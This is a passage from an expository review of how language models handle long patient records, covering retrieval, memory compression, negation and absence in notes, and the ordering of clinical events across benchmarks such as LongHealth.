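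In a typical question, the model receives recent emergency and urgent care records and has to determine whether some of the patients share an unusual combination of symptoms, such as severe vomiting with a rash. The records are too long for anyone to check the answer by reading them, so the team decides on the answer first and generates patients to fit it. Doctors rated the questions for realism, difficulty and coherence, and the team kept those that scored at least 5 out of 10 on all three.

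Performance on PopMedQA fell as the questions got longer, even for the leading models. Distraction by unrelated notes can't explain the decline, because every patient in the group matters. But longer questions usually have more patients to compare, which makes the task harder, so the decline doesn't measure the effect of length alone. The main ranking counts how often each model beat the others, which doesn't show much about how many questions it got right.

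Kaul and colleagues also tried shortening the input by giving each code a short label with a key at the start of the prompt, turning the text into images, and using a program to delete the less informative words. They also tried systems that split a question into several steps, including Claude Code with a budget of $5 per answer. Images and other general-purpose compression made models worse at following instructions, and the multi-step systems didn't improve results enough to justify their cost.

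That is discouraging for questions about groups, but the team designed most of them to be hard to split up. Mrs. Sample's dose is a much easier case because it is in one place, and a program that finds the right page can ignore the others.

### Reading the whole record or only selected passages

Retrieval means searching the record first and giving the model only the passages that look relevant. *Investigating LLM Capabilities on Long Context Comprehension for Clinical Question Answering* (AlMannaa, Tseriotou and colleagues, 2025) compared retrieval with giving the model the whole record. The study used de-identified MIMIC records and four existing sets of questions, which clinical experts had written or checked. It tested four versions of Alibaba's Qwen with 7 or 32 billion parameters, including one with extra medical training and one trained to reason at length.

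The team asked the same question with only the note that contained the answer, with all the patient's notes, with all the notes except the relevant one, and with no notes at all. Comparing the first two conditions shows the effect of a longer record when the answer stays the same. Unlike in LongHealth's Task 2, the added notes belong to the right patient, so they can help as well as distract. They did help with questions that called for a written answer.

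For retrieval, the team cut the notes into pieces of 512 tokens and ran two searches. One looked for the words of the question. The other looked for pieces with a similar meaning, which can find "heart attack" when the question says "myocardial infarction". Word search is useful for drug names and abbreviations that a meaning-based search may blur together. A formula called reciprocal rank fusion then combined the two lists:

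score of a piece = 1 / (c + rank in word search) + 1 / (c + rank in meaning search)

The constant c stops the top few places from dominating. With c at 60, a common choice, a piece that comes first in one search and thirtieth in the other scores 1/61 + 1/90 ≈ 0.028. A piece that comes fifth in both scores 2/65 ≈ 0.031, so it ranks higher. Another model then compared the remaining pieces with the question word by word and chose the best ones. The program put these in date order before passing them on. In a second version, it replaced each piece with the whole note it came from.

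Retrieval beat the full record overall but did worse on questions that required following the patient over time. This is unsurprising, since a search for the best few passages can easily miss an intermediate step. AlMannaa and colleagues also argue that earlier comparisons may have underestimated retrieval because they relied on a single search method.

The evidence is thinner for really long records. There were 6,236 questions in the four sets, but 4,796 of them came from two sets in which the patient's notes averaged only 4,000 to 6,000 tokens. Here is how the sets compare, counting all of each patient's notes:

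| Question set | Questions | Patients | Average tokens | Longest record |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CliniQG4QA | 1,287 | 36 | 4,000 | 7,000 |
| RadQA | 3,509 | 80 | 6,000 | 14,000 |
| EHRNoteQA | 962 | 962 | 9,000 | 39,000 |
| EHR-DS-QA | 478 | 70 | 46,000 | 131,000 |

Only EHR-DS-QA has records much longer, on average, than a LongHealth case, and its 478 questions concern just 70 patients. The Qwen models are also fairly old and small. A model that handles 100,000 tokens well has less to gain from a search, and may do better with the full record because a search can miss a relevant passage.

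Mixed records would need an extra precaution. AlMannaa and colleagues searched one patient's notes at a time, so their program couldn't return another patient's dose. In mixed records like those in LongHealth's Task 2, a piece cut from the middle of a letter may not contain a name, leaving the model no way to match the dose to a patient. The obvious fix is to label every piece with the patient's identity and filter by it before searching. Hospitals already file notes by patient, so this should usually be easy, although it won't catch a letter filed under the wrong name.

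To find a single stated fact, it seems best to filter the notes by patient and then retrieve the relevant passages. For questions about how an illness developed, it is safer to give the model the whole record, if it can handle the length. The software also needs a way to return no answer when the search finds nothing.

### Why engineers test memory compression on LongHealth

The stored keys and values make up what engineers call the key-value cache, or KV cache, which works as the model's short-term memory of the text. It saves the model from processing the whole record again for every new word, but it takes up a great deal of space. Qwen3-4B, one of the models that Zweiger and colleagues used, stores 73,728 numbers per token. At two bytes per number, the notes of five LongHealth patients (about 60,000 tokens) need

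73,728 × 60,000 × 2 bytes ≈ 8.8 gigabytes

The text itself would fit in less than one megabyte. A server that has to hold such a cache for each user can't serve many users at once. Eyuboglu and colleagues measured how fast an 8-billion-parameter Llama model could produce text on a single H100, a common data centre chip. Its peak output fell by a factor of 77 when the context grew from 1,000 to 120,000 tokens.

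A smaller cache would therefore save a lot of money, but only if the model could still answer questions from it. LongHealth is a convenient test of this because engineers can compress a record once, ask many questions about it, as hospital staff would, and have a program mark the answers. The records are also so dense with facts that careless compression shows up quickly.

Zweiger and colleagues also tested compression on QuALITY, a set of questions about stories and articles of 5,000 to 8,000 tokens. Qwen3-4B answered 71.1% correctly with the full text and 55.2% with a summary about a twentieth as long. On LongHealth, however, models with a summary did no better than models with no record at all. Many questions about stories concern the plot, which a summary keeps, but a summary of a patient's record will probably mention the lymphoma and leave out details such as the dose.

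Eyuboglu and colleagues compress the cache by training a much smaller one, which they call a Cartridge. The model writes questions about pieces of the record, each 512 to 4,096 tokens long, and answers them with that piece in its context. Training then adjusts the Cartridge until the model gives nearly the same answers using the Cartridge alone. On LongHealth, a Cartridge could match the accuracy of the full record with up to ten times less memory. The other compression methods tested lost accuracy even when they only halved the cache.

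Cartridges are slow to train. Zweiger and colleagues needed about 15 hours on an H100 for each one they made from their five-patient LongHealth texts. Their own method, Attention Matching, avoids this kind of training. It keeps a small selection of the original keys and gives each one extra weight to make up for the keys it drops. It then recalculates the values so that the model's attention produces almost the same output as before. These are least-squares problems, which a computer can solve directly. Processing one five-patient text takes about 15 seconds in total with the fastest version and 12 minutes with the slowest.

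Attention Matching shrank the cache by up to 50 times on some datasets with little loss, but accuracy fell faster on LongHealth than on QuALITY. At 100 times compression, Cartridges did better than Attention Matching on LongHealth. Heavy compression adds another way for extraction to fail, because a dose that was in the record the model processed may no longer be recoverable from the cache.

### Why these scores can't share a table

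Papers on compression report LongHealth accuracy, and so does Medmarks, but the numbers come from very different tests:

| Source | Patients in the context | Approximate length in tokens | Models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warner and colleagues, Task 1 | One | 10,000–12,000 | 61, from under 7 billion parameters to GPT-5.2 |
| Zweiger and colleagues | Five | 60,000 | Three, with 4 to 12 billion parameters |
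| Eyuboglu and colleagues | Ten | 100,000–120,000 | Llama, with 3 and 8 billion parameters |

In one of their experiments, Eyuboglu and colleagues report 55.3% on LongHealth for a Cartridge, about 32 points below the 87% that large models reach in Medmarks. It is impossible to tell from these two figures how much of the gap is due to compression, because the Cartridge belonged to a small model and covered ten patients, while the Medmarks models were much larger and had the text itself.

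The two compression papers aren't comparable with each other either, although both use small models. Zweiger and colleagues used five patients instead of ten because their models did worse beyond about 100,000 tokens. This changes the full-text score that a compressed cache is judged against. A Cartridge is trained on short pieces, so the model never has to read all ten patients' notes at once, and its weakness on long texts hardly affects the result. That weakness does lower the same model's score when it reads the full text.

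Suppose a small model scores 70% when it reads five patients in full and 55% when it reads ten (the numbers are invented). A compressed cache that scores 60% in both tests appears to lose 10 points in the first and gain 5 in the second, though it is equally good in each. To measure how much accuracy compression loses, an engineer has to test the same model on the same patients and questions, with the full cache and then with the compressed one. Reporting the model's score with no record also helps, because a method that only just beats that score has kept very little of the patient's history.

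## What did not happen, and what the record does not say

A model asked for a dose can find the sentence that states it. If it is asked whether a patient ever had a cardiac stress test, and she didn't, the record may contain no sentence that says so. The model then has to judge from the rest of the record whether the answer is "no" or can't be determined.

### Four kinds of absence

| Case | Example | What a reader can conclude |
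|---|---|---|
| The patient denied a finding | "Patient denies chest pain." | No chest pain, by the patient's own account |
| The doctors ruled out a diagnosis | "CT: no pulmonary embolism." | No embolism at the time of the scan |
| The notes never mention a test | The notes cover blood tests and an ECG, with nothing about a stress test | "No" if the notes would have included it, otherwise unknown |
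| The relevant note is missing | A letter refers to a cardiology report that isn't in the file | Unknown |

In the first two cases the record contains a statement, so the task is much like extraction, except that the model must also notice the word that reverses the meaning. A patient's denial is weaker evidence than a ruled-out diagnosis, because a patient who denies drinking may still drink, while doctors usually rule out a diagnosis with a test. But a ruled-out diagnosis may also appear in earlier notes as a suspicion, and a model that stops at "possible pulmonary embolism" in the emergency note will report a disease the patient never had.

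The last two cases can look identical, because in both, the model has notes that don't mention a stress test. Sometimes there is a hint that a document is missing, like the reference to the cardiology report. Without such a hint, the reader has to know how complete the file is to tell the cases apart.

### When silence means "no"

A reader can conclude that something did not happen because the record doesn't mention it only if someone would have written it down had it happened, and the reader has every document in which they would have written it. A railway timetable meets both conditions, so a traveller who finds no train at 3:15 can conclude that there isn't one. Computer scientists use the term "closed-world assumption" for treating anything missing from a database as false. If either condition fails, the safe answer is "unknown".

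Hospital notes meet the first condition for some things and not for others. A bone marrow aspiration normally leaves a procedure note and a laboratory report, and later letters often repeat the result. A headache that the patient mentioned in passing may leave no trace. Bayes' rule shows how much a reader can infer when a note doesn't mention a symptom:

odds after silence = odds before × P(no mention | symptom) / P(no mention | no symptom)

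The SimSUM expert estimated that family doctors mention shortness of breath for 95% of the patients who have it and 75% of those who don't. If a note doesn't mention it, the odds that the patient has it are therefore multiplied by 0.05/0.25 = 0.2. The estimates for pain are 75% and 30%, so the odds are multiplied by 0.25/0.70 ≈ 0.36. If a fifth of patients have each symptom, the chance that a patient has a symptom the note doesn't mention is about 5% for shortness of breath and 8% for pain. A model that always answered "no" when the note didn't mention pain would be wrong for about 8% of those patients.

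Real and fictional patients differ most on the second condition. A real patient may have had a stress test at another hospital, or ten years before the first note in the file, so the careful answer is that these notes contain no record of one, which is a weaker claim than "never". A fictional patient has only the history the writer gives her in the documents, so the tester can fairly treat a test they don't mention as one that never took place. But a model that learns to answer "never" whenever the notes don't mention a test is making an inference that a doctor can make about a real patient only after checking that the file is complete.

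### From negation rules to assertion labels

Programs that detect negation in medical text are much older than large language models. In 2001, Wendy Chapman and colleagues published NegEx, a set of rules for finding negated findings and diseases in discharge summaries. Given a term such as "chest pain", the program looks in the same sentence for a cue such as "no" or "denies", then checks whether the term falls within the cue's scope, the stretch of words it governs. In "denies chest pain but reports nausea", the scope should include "chest pain" but not "nausea". *Beyond Negation Detection* (Kocaman, Gul and colleagues, 2025) describes early rule-based programs as precise but prone to miss cases because their patterns were rigid.

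NegEx labels only whether a condition is negated. ConText, which Chapman and other colleagues published in its fuller form in 2009, also labels who has the condition (the "experiencer") and its temporal status, such as whether it is recent or part of the patient's history. The sentence "Father died of lung cancer" contains no negation, so a program that checks only for negation would wrongly attribute the cancer to the patient.

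The assertion task of 2010 came from i2b2, an American research centre that ran competitions on de-identified hospital notes. A program receives a medical problem that someone has already marked in the text and assigns it one of six labels. Kocaman and colleagues give an example of each, with its frequency in the 12,592 test items they used:

| Label | Example | Test items |
|---|---|---|
| Present | The patient's oxygen level dropped overnight | 8,622 |
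| Absent | There was no evidence of diarrhea during the stay | 2,594 |
| Possible | A small stroke was "likely embolic" | 652 |
| Hypothetical | The patient may take a painkiller if pain occurs | 445 |
| Conditional | The patient gets short of breath on the stairs | 148 |
| Associated with someone else | The patient's mother had a heart attack | 131 |

The label "absent" covers both denied findings and excluded diagnoses. The other two kinds of absence never come up because each item starts from a problem that the text mentions, so a program could get every label right without having to decide what it means when a note doesn't mention a problem.

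Kocaman and six colleagues, all employed by John Snow Labs, which sells software for this task, compared several programs on these items. Their own models scored higher than the commercial alternatives. On the "absent" label, a Llama model with 8 billion parameters that they had trained on i2b2 examples scored 0.975 out of 1, and a classifier with 110 million parameters scored 0.972. NegEx scored 0.897, OpenAI's GPT-4o 0.891, Amazon's medical text service 0.788 and Microsoft's 0.761.

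The comparison favours the trained models. They had learned i2b2's labelling conventions from its training examples, while GPT-4o had a description of the labels and one worked example. The dataset's terms also forbid sending it to cloud services, so the team replaced the identifying details and medical terms before giving the text to GPT-4o, which may have made some sentences odd. The NegEx score covers only the 1,978 "absent" items that the team could match with NegEx's output. If the other 616 count as misses, NegEx found at most 76% of the negated problems. GPT-4o is a 2024 model, so the ranking is weak evidence about current models.

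The result for the small classifier is more useful, because it suggests that recognising a negated problem within a sentence or two is fairly easy and that a hospital doesn't need a large model for it. Uncertainty was harder, and no program scored above 0.787 on the "possible" label. In 95% of cases, the relevant words were between nine words before the problem and fifteen after it. The team's Llama model performed worse when given the whole document, so they cut the text to two sentences on either side of the problem. But a model needs the whole document to conclude that a patient never had a stress test, because any part it hasn't read might mention one.

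In *Use of Generative AI to Identify Helmet Status Among Patients*, Burford, Itzkowitz and colleagues (2024) sorted 54,569 American emergency department notes about people injured on bicycles, scooters and similar vehicles into three groups: wearing a helmet, not wearing one, and unknown or not mentioned. A search for a long list of phrases put 43,507 notes, about 80%, in the last group. Treating a note that doesn't mention a helmet as "unknown" makes sense here because a doctor treating a broken wrist may never ask about one.

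The researchers then gave the notes to ChatGPT, running GPT-4, in November and December 2023. With a one-sentence prompt, it classified 4,072 of the 5,980 patients without helmets as wearing one. It misinterpreted the word "unhelmeted" 1,594 times. With a more detailed prompt, it instead classified 4,550 helmeted patients as "unknown". When the prompt contained every phrase from the search list, ChatGPT's results matched the search almost perfectly, but in three of the four repeat sessions it again classified about 2,900 unhelmeted patients as helmeted.

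ChatGPT received the notes as a data file, so it may have written a crude search for "helmet" instead of processing each note as text. That would explain its trouble with "unhelmeted". Current models are unlikely to repeat these failures.

### The examination Mrs. Sample never had

In the negation question that Eyuboglu and colleagues reprint, the model must pick which of five examinations Mrs. Sample never had. The options include bone marrow aspiration and cardiac stress testing.

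One of her letters gives the findings of a head MRI, so a model can rule out that option. It then looks for the other examinations, which may appear under different names. The notes might record aspiration of cerebrospinal fluid (the fluid around the brain and spinal cord) as a lumbar puncture, or pulmonary function testing as spirometry. Once the model has found three more examinations, the remaining option is the answer. The model has reached it by finding four stated facts, without judging whether an examination missing from the record was never done.

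The question also presupposes that one of the five examinations never took place, so the model doesn't have to make that judgement. A doctor who asks whether Mrs. Sample has had a stress test doesn't give the model that information.

A model can even do well without finding all four. If it finds three, it has an even chance of guessing correctly between the remaining two. Suppose it finds each examination with probability q, independently of the others, and guesses among the options it hasn't crossed out. Its chance of a correct answer is

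(1 − q⁵) / (5 × (1 − q))

With q at 0.9, this is about 0.82, although the model finds all four examinations only 66% of the time (0.9⁴).

The item becomes a test of negation if the record mentions the missing examination. For example, one letter might include a recommendation for pulmonary function testing before the next round of treatment, and a later one might include a note that the patient was too ill for it. A model that counts every mention as a completed examination would then rule out the right answer. The model has to tell planned examinations from completed ones, much as an assertion program does. Two questions with the same wording can therefore test different abilities, depending on the notes.

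To test whether a model can tell that an examination was not done, a tester could ask about each examination separately and offer "yes", "no" and "cannot tell" as answers. The model could then no longer find the answer by eliminating the other examinations. But four of the five correct answers would be "yes", so a model that always answered "yes" would score 80%. The tester should therefore report the score on the "no" questions separately.

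A model that answers "yes" can cite the passage describing the test as evidence, but if it answers "no" because the records don't mention the test, it has no passage to cite. At best, it can list the documents it searched and the related tests it found, such as an ultrasound scan of the heart. A doctor could use that list to spot that the cardiology letters were missing.

### Questions with "not" in them

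Assertion programs deal with negation in the record, but the question about Mrs. Sample is itself negated, and models can misinterpret that too.

Yoon, Lim and colleagues (2026), in *How Do LLMs Change Predictions Under Negation?*, negated ordinary questions by adding "not", "n't", "never" or "by no means". For example, "What is the capital of Spain?" became "What is not the capital of Spain?", for which any other city is an acceptable answer. They built 105,048 such pairs from six existing sets of questions, two of them about pictures, and tested eight models. When a model had answered the original question correctly, they checked whether its answer changed for the negated one.

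The models often repeated their original answer. Gemma 3 27B, an open model from Google, did so in 37% of cases and Llama 3.1 8B in 71%, while the commercial models Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.6 Luna did so in about 40% and in 52%. When the answer did change, the new one was nearly always of the right kind, such as another city. Models were also more likely to repeat an answer when they were more confident of it. This is surprising, because someone who is sure that Madrid is the capital of Spain should find it easier to avoid saying so.

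To explain this, Yoon and colleagues studied four open models, mainly Gemma 3 12B. They copied parts of a model's internal state between the plain and negated versions of a question and measured how the answer changed. The effect of "not" passes mostly through the words that set the type of answer ("the capital of"), then reaches the last position in the prompt, where the model forms its answer. The change at that position is similar whatever the question is about, so it works as a general signal for negation. Subtracting this signal restored the original answer in up to 48.6% of cases.

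The signal affects the later layers of the model in three ways. Some attention heads, the components that set how much weight each token gets, give less weight to "Spain", which weakens the retrieval of "Madrid". Other heads give more weight to "the capital of", which keeps the answer a city. Certain neurons also raise the scores of particular cities, such as Paris, and these tend to be the same few cities whatever the original answer was.

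The model lowers Madrid's score, raises the score of a favourite answer and produces whichever scores higher. It doesn't appear to recall Madrid as the answer to exclude and then choose something else, as a person could. If Madrid's score starts far enough ahead, the model still produces it. The model is also more likely to repeat the answer it should avoid when that answer is its favourite, as Paris would be in a question about France.

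The failures fit this account. In one important attention head, the weight on words such as "Spain" fell from 36.3% to 8.6% when the model successfully changed its answer. When the model repeated itself, the weight fell only from 38.1% to 17.2%, so the correction was present but too weak. Doubling the changes in the selected neurons cut the repetition rate in these failed cases from 100% to 58.6%.

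Yoon and colleagues then trained Gemma 3 12B to make larger corrections when its original answer was more confident. On held-out questions from the set they had trained it on, the share of answers that changed rose from 58% to 97%. On the other five sets, it rose from 47% to 85%. The training had little effect on the model's general ability. Ordinary training on example answers produced similar rates of change, but the model learned to repeat the same few replacements.

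The repetition rates don't show how often models get negation questions about patients wrong. "What is not the capital of Spain?" is a strange question, and a model may answer it as if the "not" were a mistake, whereas it is normal to ask which examination a patient never had. LongHealth also supplies five options, and Eyuboglu and colleagues told their models to think step by step, so a model could list the completed examinations before choosing. Yoon and colleagues studied the point just before the first word of the answer, when a model that answers immediately has no such list to use.

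The finding still deserves attention, though. Two of the six sets, PhantomWiki and SynthWorlds, ask about invented people, which makes them the closest to a fictional record. GPT-5.6 Luna repeated itself more than its average on both, in 61% and 68% of cases. Claude Sonnet 5 did so in 65% of cases on SynthWorlds but only 33% on PhantomWiki, which is below its average. The mechanism also suggests which mistakes to look for. Bone marrow aspiration is a typical examination for a lymphoma patient, so a model may associate it strongly with Mrs. Sample's diagnosis. If the "never" in the question has too little effect, the model could choose bone marrow aspiration because of that association. A tester could check by asking each question in two forms, one about an examination the patient had and one about one she never had, and counting how often the model gives the same answer to both.

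Wang and Chen (2025), in *Evaluating Large Language Models for Evidence-Based Clinical Question Answering*, report a different weakness, on questions whose correct answer was "No". They drew questions from 289 guideline documents by American professional societies and insurers, with "Yes", "No" and "No evidence" as the possible answers. GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, answered 56.3% of all the questions correctly, but only 31.6% of those whose answer was "No". One question was whether dry needling, in which a therapist inserts thin needles into muscles, adds any benefit to physiotherapy for chronic neck pain. The model answered "Yes", although the guideline stated that dry needling "provides no added benefit".

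Wang and Chen attribute such errors to double negatives and complicated ways of saying that a treatment doesn't work. But the model apparently received the question without the guideline text, in which case it can't have misread the wording. It may have answered as if a treatment mentioned in a question probably works. Their results on systematic reviews, which pool the studies on a medical question, support this explanation. GPT-4o-mini's accuracy on those was 60.3% with the question alone and 91.6% with the right abstract, so most of its question-only errors came from not having the text.

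On the systematic reviews, the larger GPT-5 without the abstracts answered "No evidence" for only 37% of the questions where that was correct, and it was right 30% of the time when it gave that answer. Some of these apparent errors may be faults in the answer key, because GPT-4o wrote both the questions and the key, and a manual check of 100 found 86 fully consistent with their sources. Both models are now old, but the same problem could arise with patient records, since lacking the relevant note is much like lacking the abstract.

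### When the notes are missing

LongHealth's Task 3 gives a model only other patients' notes, so "Cannot be answered" is always the right choice. There seem to be no published scores on it for the current leading models. Warner and colleagues report LongHealth averages for Tasks 1 and 2. *CLUE* (2024), a suite of six clinical tasks that includes LongHealth, has results for 25 models but predates the current generation. The Medmarks suite has two related tests. MetaMedQA contains 1,373 questions and checks whether models recognise the ones that have no answer. Med-HALT includes questions whose correct answer is "none of the above". Both use exam-style questions, so they don't show whether a model notices that a patient's notes are missing.

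A Task 3 score on its own would be hard to interpret anyway, because a model that abstained every time would get 100%. Mixing in answerable questions exposes such a model, but a single combined score can still mislead. Suppose a tester asks 400 questions with the patient's notes and the same 400 without them (the results are invented):

| Model | Correct with the notes | Correct without the notes | Combined score |
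|---|---|---|---|
| Always abstains | 0 of 400 | 400 of 400 | 50% |
| Never abstains | 350 of 400 | 0 of 400 | 44% |
| Usually abstains when it should | 330 of 400 | 300 of 400 | 79% |

The model that always abstains is useless, yet it scores higher than one that answers 350 questions correctly. This ranking depends on the share of questions that are unanswerable. If only one in ten were, always abstaining would score 10% and never abstaining about 79%. It is better to report both the share of unanswerable questions that the model answered and the share of answerable questions on which it abstained. A hospital can then decide how to weigh the two kinds of error. An unnecessary "cannot be answered" makes a doctor spend a few minutes searching, whereas an unfounded "no" about a drug allergy could injure the patient.

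The tester must also offer "Cannot be answered" with every question. If the option appears only when the notes are missing, its presence reveals the answer, and a model could learn to choose it whenever it appears. A good result on Task 1 wouldn't reveal this, because a model can't abstain unnecessarily when the option isn't offered.

Leaving out all of a patient's notes is also a fairly easy version of the test, since the model only has to notice that none of the documents is about Mrs. Sample. On a ward, one letter is more likely to be missing than all of her notes. The study that compared retrieval with full records on MIMIC data included a condition like this, in which only the note with the answer was removed. A tester could do the same with LongHealth by deleting one document at a time and rechecking the answer key.

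*MedBench v5* (2026), a clinical benchmark for models that process images as well as text, includes a condition with information left out. It measures a Gap Detection Rate and an Inquiry Rate, which suggests that models get credit for noticing the gap and for asking about it. Asking is often the most useful response on a ward, where someone can request the missing letter. The benchmark also has a Redundant Inquiry Ratio, presumably because a model that always asked for more documents would be no more useful than one that always abstained.

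## The order of events and facts that change over time

When a drug's dose changes, the discharge note contains several true statements about the dose, and the model has to identify which one applies at the time the doctor is asking about. This differs from a test that never took place, which the note doesn't mention.

### When someone wrote it, when it happened and how long it held

Suppose the record of an invented patient, Mrs. Keller, contains three notes about bisoprolol, a drug that slows the heart:

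| Date of the note | What it says | Date of the event | What holds afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 March | "Started bisoprolol 2.5 mg daily on 10 March." | 10 March | 2.5 mg, until 19 May |
| 2 June | "Increased bisoprolol to 5 mg two weeks ago." | 19 May | 5 mg, until 12 September |
| 20 September | "Stopped bisoprolol on admission because of slow pulse." | 12 September | No bisoprolol |

If a doctor asks in October what dose of bisoprolol she takes now, the only correct answer is that she no longer takes it. The other two sentences are still true and would be the right source for a question about April or June.

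The date of a note is usually at the top, but the events it describes may have happened days or decades earlier. How long a fact held is harder to find, because its start and end are normally recorded in different notes. For example, someone writing a discharge summary in March couldn't know that a dose would change in May.

The newest note can also be out of date. On 25 May, Mrs. Keller was taking 5 mg, but the latest note in her file still gave 2.5 mg. A model reading the file that day could not have found the new dose there. If a model is given the file in October and asked what she took on 25 May, it should answer 5 mg, because the June letter gives the date of the change.

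Sometimes one document describes a patient at two different times. Dietrich, Krebs and colleagues (2019), in *Replicating medication trend studies using ad hoc information extraction*, searched discharge letters from the University Hospital of Würzburg for drugs. The medication section nearly always listed the drugs at discharge, and in 18% of letters it also listed those at admission. The team used ConText, which can label events as past, to filter out drugs that patients no longer took. Their program found drug names with an F1 score (a combination of precision and recall) of 0.983, but the answer key marked every drug named in the section, so this score doesn't measure how well the program separated current drugs from stopped ones.

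### From scattered mentions to one answer

To answer the question about Mrs. Keller, a model has to do the following, though not necessarily in this order:

1. Find every mention of bisoprolol, including any under a brand name.
2. Give each mention a date.
3. Convert relative expressions. "Two weeks ago" in a letter of 2 June means 19 May, and "on admission" means nothing without the admission date.
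4. Merge mentions of the same event. If the September summary also refers to "the dose increase in spring", that is the increase of 19 May and not another one.
5. Put the events in order.
6. Choose the state that held on the date the question asks about.

The third step is difficult even for people when the wording is vague. In *Two-Stage Extraction of Clinical Course Information From Psychiatric Discharge Summaries*, Chen, Tseng and colleagues (2026) studied 500 summaries from National Taiwan University Hospital, most of them in English. A psychiatrist and a language researcher labelled the events and time expressions in 12,947 sentences. On a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement, they scored 0.90 for calendar dates but only 0.47 for phrases such as "recent years" or "during childhood". Accepting only one exact date as the correct answer for such phrases would be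 arbitrary.

Chen and colleagues then trained four open models, mostly with about 8 billion parameters, to label the sentences. The best, a version of Mistral, had an F1 score of 0.991 for calendar dates and 0.976 for periods with a stated beginning and end. It scored only 0.740 for lengths of time with no stated beginning or end, such as "untreated for 3 to 4 years", and the other three models scored between 0.51 and 0.57. These low scores matter for facts that change over time, because notes often give the length of a period without its beginning.

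Merging is necessary because hospital notes repeat so much information. *VISTA Architect* (2026) describes a system for tumor boards, the meetings at which specialists discuss a cancer patient's treatment. The system keeps one layer that represents the record as the staff wrote it and builds a second layer of clinical events on top. An operation mentioned in many notes becomes a single event in the second layer, linked to those notes. *A Living Benchmark for Information Retrieval from Electronic Health Records* (2026) uses a similar list of dated facts, without duplicates, to generate questions a doctor might ask when admitting a patient. Some questions concern events in the past two years and others concern older events.

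A model can merge separate events or fail to merge mentions of the same event. For example, it may mistake two chest CTs taken a month apart for one scan mentioned in two letters, or count one scan twice because it has two names.

### Mr. Williams's scans

The LongHealth sorting question that Eyuboglu and colleagues reprint has exactly this problem with names. It asks for the order in which John Williams, the patient with multiple myeloma, had his scans. (It actually asks in which order "she" had them, but that slip shouldn't affect the answer.) Two of the names are "CT Whole Body" and "Whole Body CT scan", as if these were different examinations. With letters added, and an asterisk wherever the question uses the second name, the options are:

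| Option | Order of scans |
|---|---|
| A | Whole-body CT, spine MR, spine CT, PET-CT, chest CT, whole-body CT, whole-body CT* |
| B | Whole-body CT*, spine CT, whole-body CT, spine MR, chest CT, PET-CT, whole-body CT |
| C | Whole-body CT, whole-body CT, chest CT, chest CT, PET-CT, spine MR, spine CT, whole-body CT*, chest X-ray |
| D | Chest CT, spine CT, whole-body CT, whole-body CT*, PET-CT, spine MR, and a CT whose full name is missing in print |
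| E | Whole-body CT*, spine CT, whole-body CT, spine MR, chest CT, whole-body CT, PET-CT |

The two names probably both mean a whole-body CT. If so, options A, B, C and E all begin with that scan and D begins with a chest CT, so a model that identifies just the first scan can rule out only D. If the names mean different scans, A and C begin with one and B and E with the other, so identifying the first scan leaves at most two options.

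The wording could even favour a less knowledgeable reader. If the names come from the headings of different reports, a model can discard three options by comparing the options with the heading of the earliest report. A radiologist who treats the two names as the same examination would ignore that clue.

Even without it, answering doesn't require the full order. Seven scans make 21 pairs, but at most three comparisons are enough to choose an option. If the spine MR came before the spine CT, the answer is A or C, and the order of the PET-CT and the first chest CT decides between them. If the spine CT came before the spine MR, the answer is D if the chest CT was earlier than the spine CT. If it wasn't, the answer is B or E, depending on whether the PET-CT came before or after the last whole-body CT.

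A model can choose correctly by identifying enough of the order to reject the other four options, or by guessing, which works one time in five. A correct choice therefore doesn't show that the model dated all the scans. It is still better evidence of reading than many medical questions provide, because the usual course of myeloma gives little help with the order. The PET-CT in the question uses PSMA, a marker associated with prostate cancer, so its place in a myeloma patient's history is hard to predict.

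Sorting events covers only part of what facts that change over time require. A scan is a completed event, so the order of past scans is the same whether the doctor asks in June or in October. The model does not have to work out when something stopped being true, or choose between an old state and a new one.

A tester with a list of dated facts could ask about several dates. For Mrs. Keller, the questions would be what dose of bisoprolol she took on 1 April, what dose she took on 1 June and what dose she takes now. All three could have the same options: 2.5 mg, 5 mg, 10 mg, none and "Cannot be answered". A model that always uses the newest sentence gets only the last question right, and one that uses the first sentence it finds may get only the April question right. Giving credit only when all three answers are correct would catch both errors.

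### How often models misdate events

In *CliniCIRCA*, Zhang, Ishfaq and colleagues (2026) counted dating errors in 52 real discharge summaries from an older release of MIMIC. All the patients had at least one mental health diagnosis, although many were in hospital for something else. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro split the summaries into 15,891 single events, about 306 per summary, then labelled each event with an exact date, an approximate date, "before admission" or "indeterminate". Human annotators checked every event and took the errors they found to clinicians.

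They corrected 629 errors, of which 608 concerned time. The other 21 included seven pieces of information that the model had made up. The errors amounted to under 4% of the events but were spread over 50 of the 52 summaries. So Gemini rarely got the events themselves wrong, but made more mistakes about when they happened.

Weaker models showed a much bigger difference. Zhang and colleagues had a newer model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, rate 11 models from 1 to 5. MedGemma 27B, Google's open medical model, averaged 4.98 for both completeness and keeping the meaning of the text, but 2.67 for dates and labels. A tester who asked it only extraction questions would overestimate how well it had understood the record.

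Gemini 2.5 Pro made 175 errors by giving a date to something that should have had none. Of these, 151 were drugs that patients were already taking when they arrived, and 24 were facts such as age or sex. The model usually gave them the admission date. A doctor who relied on such a timeline could think that a drug the patient had taken for years was a new treatment, and might then blame it for symptoms that began on the ward.

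The automatic judge missed 169 of these 175 errors. It reported 602 timing errors, almost the same number as the people did, but many were different errors. A tester who compared only the totals would conclude that the judge was reliable.

Some of the difficulty comes from the labels. "Before admission" covers both an operation ten years ago and a drug the patient still takes, so the label doesn't show which treatments are current. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that a date-based scheme fits lasting states badly, and suggest recording the interval during which each state holds.

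Hospital summaries contain dates, but in MedTempo, a benchmark that He, Arif and colleagues (2026) introduce in *CRAFT*, a model has to infer the order of events mostly from the wording of reports. The reports come from the American system for collecting suspected side effects of vaccines, and concern three COVID-19 vaccines. The model receives a report and a list of symptoms, and has to arrange the symptoms in stages from earliest to latest, putting symptoms that began together in the same stage. The test uses 3,166 reports, typically with about 100 words, six or seven symptoms and three stages.

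These texts are typically about a sixtieth as long as a LongHealth record, but the models still did badly. With the full method that He and colleagues propose, Claude Sonnet 4.5 reproduced the whole sequence correctly for 37.1% of reports, GPT-4.1 for 35.6%, Llama 3.3 70B for 28.0% and MedGemma 27B for 20.9%. The two commercial models date from 2025 and are no longer among the strongest, but the result suggests that long context isn't the only thing that makes ordering hard.

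The score is strict. In one report, the patient couldn't sleep, then had muscle trouble, then shingles, then memory loss. GPT-4.1 at first put shingles and memory loss in the same stage, which made the whole answer wrong. He and colleagues also report a gentler measure, Kendall's tau, which compares the symptoms two at a time:

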